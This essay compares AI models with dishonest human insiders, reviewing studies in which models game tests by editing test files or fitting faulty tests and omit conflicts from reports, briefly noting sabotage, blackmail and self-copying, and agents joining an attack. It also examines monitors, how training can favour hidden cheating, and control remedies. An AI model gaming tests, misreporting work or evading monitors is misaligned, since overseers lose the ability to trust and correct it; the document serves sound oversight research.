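AI models increasingly have access to sensitive systems. More than 1.3 million people have used GenAI.mil, the US military's AI platform, and other models run on classified networks. In experiments, models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and tried to copy themselves to other computers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that do these things in contrived tests may not do them in real use.

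They don't have to show that a model means harm, because the American definition covers damage done "wittingly or unwittingly". The international definition that Bunn and Sagan criticised requires malice. But most American rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover AI models. The memorandum recommends that the government:

- test each model adversarially in conditions like those of its intended job
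- monitor it continuously, and report and block misaligned actions
- add controls that would prevent damage even if a model got past the tests and the monitoring
- define which behaviour disqualifies a model from access, and set procedures for containing it, revoking its access and reviewing the case

Two insiders with the same access can do the same damage for different reasons, and whether a remedy aimed at motives works depends on those reasons. Pistillo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the risk from models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Their proposal is sounder than that claim, because none of its four recommendations requires a model to fear punishment or feel loyalty.

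*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) compares AI insiders with human ones. Martin once ran the British government's authority on personnel security. He and Mercer found that most checks on job applicants, such as criminal record checks, have no direct equivalent for a model, but that most measures for existing staff do, including access controls, monitoring and investigation.

### What they have in common

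Organisations judge both employees and models by proxies. Commanders at Malmstrom promoted officers based on their exam scores, and developers reward programming models for passing automated tests. In both cases the pressure to cheat is greatest when honest work cannot succeed. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym before the July 2026 break-in. Those tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their message board.

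Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested whether theories of human crime fit test-gaming by AI models. They gave seven models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. They told the models to follow the specification, leave the test file alone and pass every test, which was impossible. Each model made 120 attempts. Two Claude models never cheated, and the other five cheated in 467 of their 600 attempts, mostly by changing their programs to fit the faulty test.

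In 97% of the 467 cases, those models' reasoning identified the conflict, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. Only 30% of the final reports explained the conflict clearly. The models' reasoning also included excuses familiar to criminologists. One model edited the test file after reasoning that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary", a rationale similar to the "theory of justification" that lawyers found at Chubu Electric.

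The similar excuses are weak evidence of similar causes, because models learn from text in which people make excuses. The behaviour is better evidence, because these models knew which requirement they were breaking, chose the measured result over it and often left the conflict out of the report.

Some rule-breaking models were open about it, though. Kimi K3 cheated in 83 attempts but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of them, so those 70 count as disobedience but hardly as falsification.

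### What a model might want

TEPCO's engineers and Malmstrom's officers had careers to protect, but it is less clear that a model has any lasting interest of its own. Ozer and Nti measured models' impatience, expressed as a discount rate, with a questionnaire that offers choices between a small sum now and a larger one later. A sentence about being under pressure raised the rate 2.8-fold in a new conversation, but 12.6-fold when it followed an earlier set of answers. They concluded that the models were responding to cues in the conversation rather than showing a stable trait.

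The programming tasks support the same conclusion. When Ozer and Nti added an instruction that the specification took priority over the tests, cheating fell to zero across 280 attempts. A clearer rule would probably have reduced cheating much less at Malmstrom, where many officers already knew they were cheating.

This result may make the models look better than they are, because the added text also said that reporting the conflict was acceptable. That removed the reward for cheating as well as the ambiguity. *CheatBench* (2026), a comparison of nine AI agents, found that adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions reduced cheating but did not end it.

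### Fines, dismissal and warnings

A threat of dismissal influences people who want to keep their jobs. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, a threat of shutdown made little difference to three of the models that cheated, which did so in 68% of attempts without pressure and 67% under the threat. Telling them that they had repeatedly failed and been criticised raised the rate to 86%.

With a notice that a human auditor would review every file change, cheating fell from 97% to 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 95% to 43% for Kimi K3, but hardly changed for the other three models. These comparisons of particular threats and models were exploratory. In the analysis planned beforehand, neither pressure nor the notice had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests.

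Fines can backfire. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models advise a company on buying printer toner. A regulation required a certified supplier, the cheapest of which charged $5,200, while an uncertified one charged $2,800. Stated as a command with no penalty, the rule got full compliance from Gemini 3 Flash. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34%. If the chance of an audit were 20%, the expected fine would be

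0.20 × $2,400 = $480

against a saving of $2,400. Gemini complied fully again when the fine was large and an audit likely. Five of the twelve models complied every time even with the small fine.

People sometimes react the same way. In a study of day-care centres, more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for being late. But in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, the company would have paid the fine, so the result shows how models respond to an employer's costs, not whether punishment would deter them. The closer human parallel is a Kobe Steel manager falsifying data to protect an order.

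*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) tested penalties on AI agents in a simulated society. One agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Its instructions were to create conflict, and in its reasoning it counted being reported as more conflict. An agent with different instructions might have stopped, so this case is a good example of penalties failing to deter an agent but poor evidence of how often that happens.

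### Copies that share faults

Organisations often have a second person check the first person's work. This helps most when the two tend to miss different things. If each checker misses a false record with probability *m*, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

Suppose each checker misses 20% of false records.

| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Chance that both miss a false record |
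|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 4.0% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% |
| 0.77 | 16.3% |
| 1 (always the same misses) | 20.0% |

The middle values come from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Detecting false records is a different task, and the correlation there could be much lower. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.25 when pairs of models judged whether claims were true.

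Martin and Mercer suggest having models from different vendors check one another. This should work better than using copies of one model, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors. But the advantage may shrink as models become more capable, because both that study and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

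Copies of a model can still act differently, because models generate text partly at random. During the July break-in, one agent refused to join an attack that hundreds of others joined. But none of the agents alerted a human, as a whistleblower would have.

### Rerunning, retraining and looking inside

Investigators can put a model through the same temptation a thousand times with no memory of earlier attempts, which they can't do with an employee. Ozer and Nti's main run of 600 attempts cost $14.23, or about 2.4 cents each. No cheating in 120 attempts is good evidence that the true rate is below about 2.5%, since a model that cheated more often would probably have done so at least once. Three thousand clean attempts would lower that limit to about 0.1% and cost roughly $71. Longer tasks would cost much more. The limit also applies only to situations like the test, and a model that recognises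 the test could pass every time.

Rerunning a task is also a better way to find out whether a model cheats than asking it what it would do. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas but cheated in 86% of the programming attempts.

Retraining can change a model's behaviour directly, but a badly designed penalty can teach it to hide its cheating. Hochberg worked out when this happens. In an invented example, a model earns a reward of 1 for passing an impossible task by cheating. The effort of cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding it subtracts another 0.05. A monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and a caught model gets no reward.

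| Action on an impossible task | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Cheat openly | 1 − 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.05 |
| Cheat and hide it | 1 − 0.30 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.60 |
| Give up | 0 |

Training would favour hidden cheating here unless the monitor caught more than 85% of it. Above that rate, training would favour open cheating, because its reward of 0.05 is still higher than the reward for giving up. If the monitor caught only 30% of hidden cheating, hidden cheating would replace open cheating, and the developer might think the penalty had worked.

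Hochberg considers two better options. The developer can repair the flaw that lets cheating earn a reward, or reward the model for truthfully reporting that a task is impossible. In the example, a reward of 0.70 for such a report would be worth more than hidden cheating, but it might also lead the model to report solvable tasks as impossible. If honest work on solvable tasks is worth 0.65 after subtracting effort, the developer would have to check more than 7% of the reports and withhold the reward for false ones. According to Hochberg, OpenAI is now expanding its graders to reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks. Wernher von Braun applied the same principle when he gave champagne to an engineer who confessed a mistake.

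Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity with probes, simple programs trained to recognise patterns such as whether the model represents a claim as true. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, probes reduced the share of false claims that two models both got wrong from 13.3% to 9.1%. The improvement came from greater accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as the models' answers. Training can make a probe less reliable. Hochberg's analysis of 266 published training runs found problems despite low probe scores, and some of these appeared only in checks of the models' behaviour.

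### Byrnes and Achiam on high-reliability engineering

The comparison with employees concerns trust, and a related dispute is whether engineers could make advanced AI so reliable that trust would matter less. In 2021 Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote on Twitter that adopting safety practices from other engineering professions would be enough, and that the AI safety community's rejection of them was "one of the dumbest mistakes" such clever people had ever made. A year later Achiam called for a specification of hundreds of pages, with required behaviour and acceptable error rates for each use of AI.

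Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in February 2026 with the post *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Achiam was then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. Achiam next became the company's "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and had left by August, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

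Byrnes worked as a physicist at a firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and an instrument for a spacecraft that flew through the sun's outer atmosphere. In Byrnes's rough description of their method, engineers establish exactly what a device must do and in what conditions, then build a detailed model of how it works. They run tests that produce many measurements to compare with the model's predictions, because a simple pass could hide something they had overlooked.

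Byrnes argues that nobody could write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company. Jeff Bezos had no instructions in 1994 for running a cloud computing business, which did not yet exist. An AGI would be valuable because it could do things nobody had thought of. Listing prohibitions would not solve the problem either, because a clever system that followed only the letter of the list would find loopholes. If a system reliably followed the spirit of the list, an instruction not to do bad things would be enough.

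Byrnes nevertheless thinks the engineers' standards are the bare minimum. AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a real chance to seize power, just as the spacecraft instrument had to work the first time it reached the sun's atmosphere. The specification for AGI might describe the system's motives instead of its actions, but Byrnes does not know how to write or test such a specification. Byrnes also doubts that AI companies have the culture, time or desire to work this way.

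Readers raised several objections in the comments:

- Companies already write long specifications for their current models and expand them as the models improve, so Achiam's approach may look more practical to people who distrust predictions about future AI.
- Engineers could make AI highly reliable at narrow tasks, even if this did not solve every problem. Byrnes replied that a car tested on a warm, dry indoor track may still fail at speed in cold rain.
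- Safety engineers can specify the outcomes they must prevent without specifying everything a system should do.
- Troynikov proposed applying the engineers' methods to things they understand, such as computing power, electricity and a switch that cuts off a data centre.
- If 99.9% of copies of a model behaved well, engineers could combine them into a more reliable system.

The last suggestion depends on the copies failing independently. If each of three copies misbehaves in one case out of 1,000, independently of the others, all three will misbehave together in one case out of a billion. If they share the same fault, all three will still misbehave together in one case out of 1,000.

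The human cases count partly against Achiam. TEPCO's containment test had an exact numerical limit, and staff faked the result anyway. Byrnes's list of good practices includes people who care about getting things right "even when nobody is watching", and such people were missing in the TEPCO case. A specification makes it possible to say that a result is false, but someone still has to check it. Troynikov's switch is more promising because it does not depend on an honest report from the model, although somebody has to decide when to use it.

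### The developer as the falsifying firm

People often merge two comparisons. In one, an AI developer resembles Kobe Steel or Volkswagen, and humans mislead customers and regulators. Their motives are familiar, including sales, deadlines and reputation, so most remedies for human dishonesty should carry over. These include auditors whom the company does not choose or pay, random re-measurement, protection for informants and penalties for false statements. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that courts, contracts and regulation still apply to the organisations that run agents.

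Some of these remedies need evidence that only developers hold. Hochberg wants them to report to an outside body on incidents, the fixes they made and independent checks of the results. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They found that such customers would benefit from a safety case, a structured argument that the underlying model is safe, but that developers do not currently provide one. By contrast, parts makers buying aluminium from Kobe Steel received certificates, although some were false.

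Outsiders could test whether these remedies work by rerunning a random sample of each developer's published evaluations on the same models. As in the Gujarat trial, they could compare developers that have independent auditors with developers that choose their own. If false results were equally common in both groups, independent auditing would have failed. If every score were accurate but the models behaved worse in use than in tests, the developers would be reporting honestly, and auditing their reports would not solve the problem.

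### The model as the falsifying employee

In the other comparison, the model misleads its own developer. Fewer of the remedies used for dishonest employees apply here, and testers can check each one by giving the model planted opportunities to cheat.

| Human remedy | Does it carry over? | What would show that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules and a safe way to report failure | Probably | The model still cheats when it can report an impossible task without losing its reward |
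| Random re-measurement | Yes, if the model does not control the second test | The model passes hidden tests but does badly in ordinary use |
| Restricted access to records | Yes | The model alters records that it had no permission to change |
| Warnings of audits or dismissal | For some models | Cheating stays the same as the stated chance of being caught rises |
| A second checker | Partly | The second model misses the same planted cheating as the first |
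| Reports from colleagues | There is little sign of it so far | Copies that see planted cheating do not use a channel for reporting it |

Restricting access and re-measuring are the safest choices because they work regardless of why a model cheats. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, hidden tests based on the specification would have exposed most of the cheating, but protecting the test file would have stopped little of it. Remedies meant to work through fear or conscience need testing on each new model, because the same notice about an auditor cut one model's cheating by more than half and left another's unchanged.

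The equivalent of dismissing an employee is withdrawing the model. That stops the model concerned, but a replacement trained on the same tasks with the same graders may learn the same habit. *CheatBench* found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often on matched tasks than newer models from the same companies, even after finding an opportunity to cheat.
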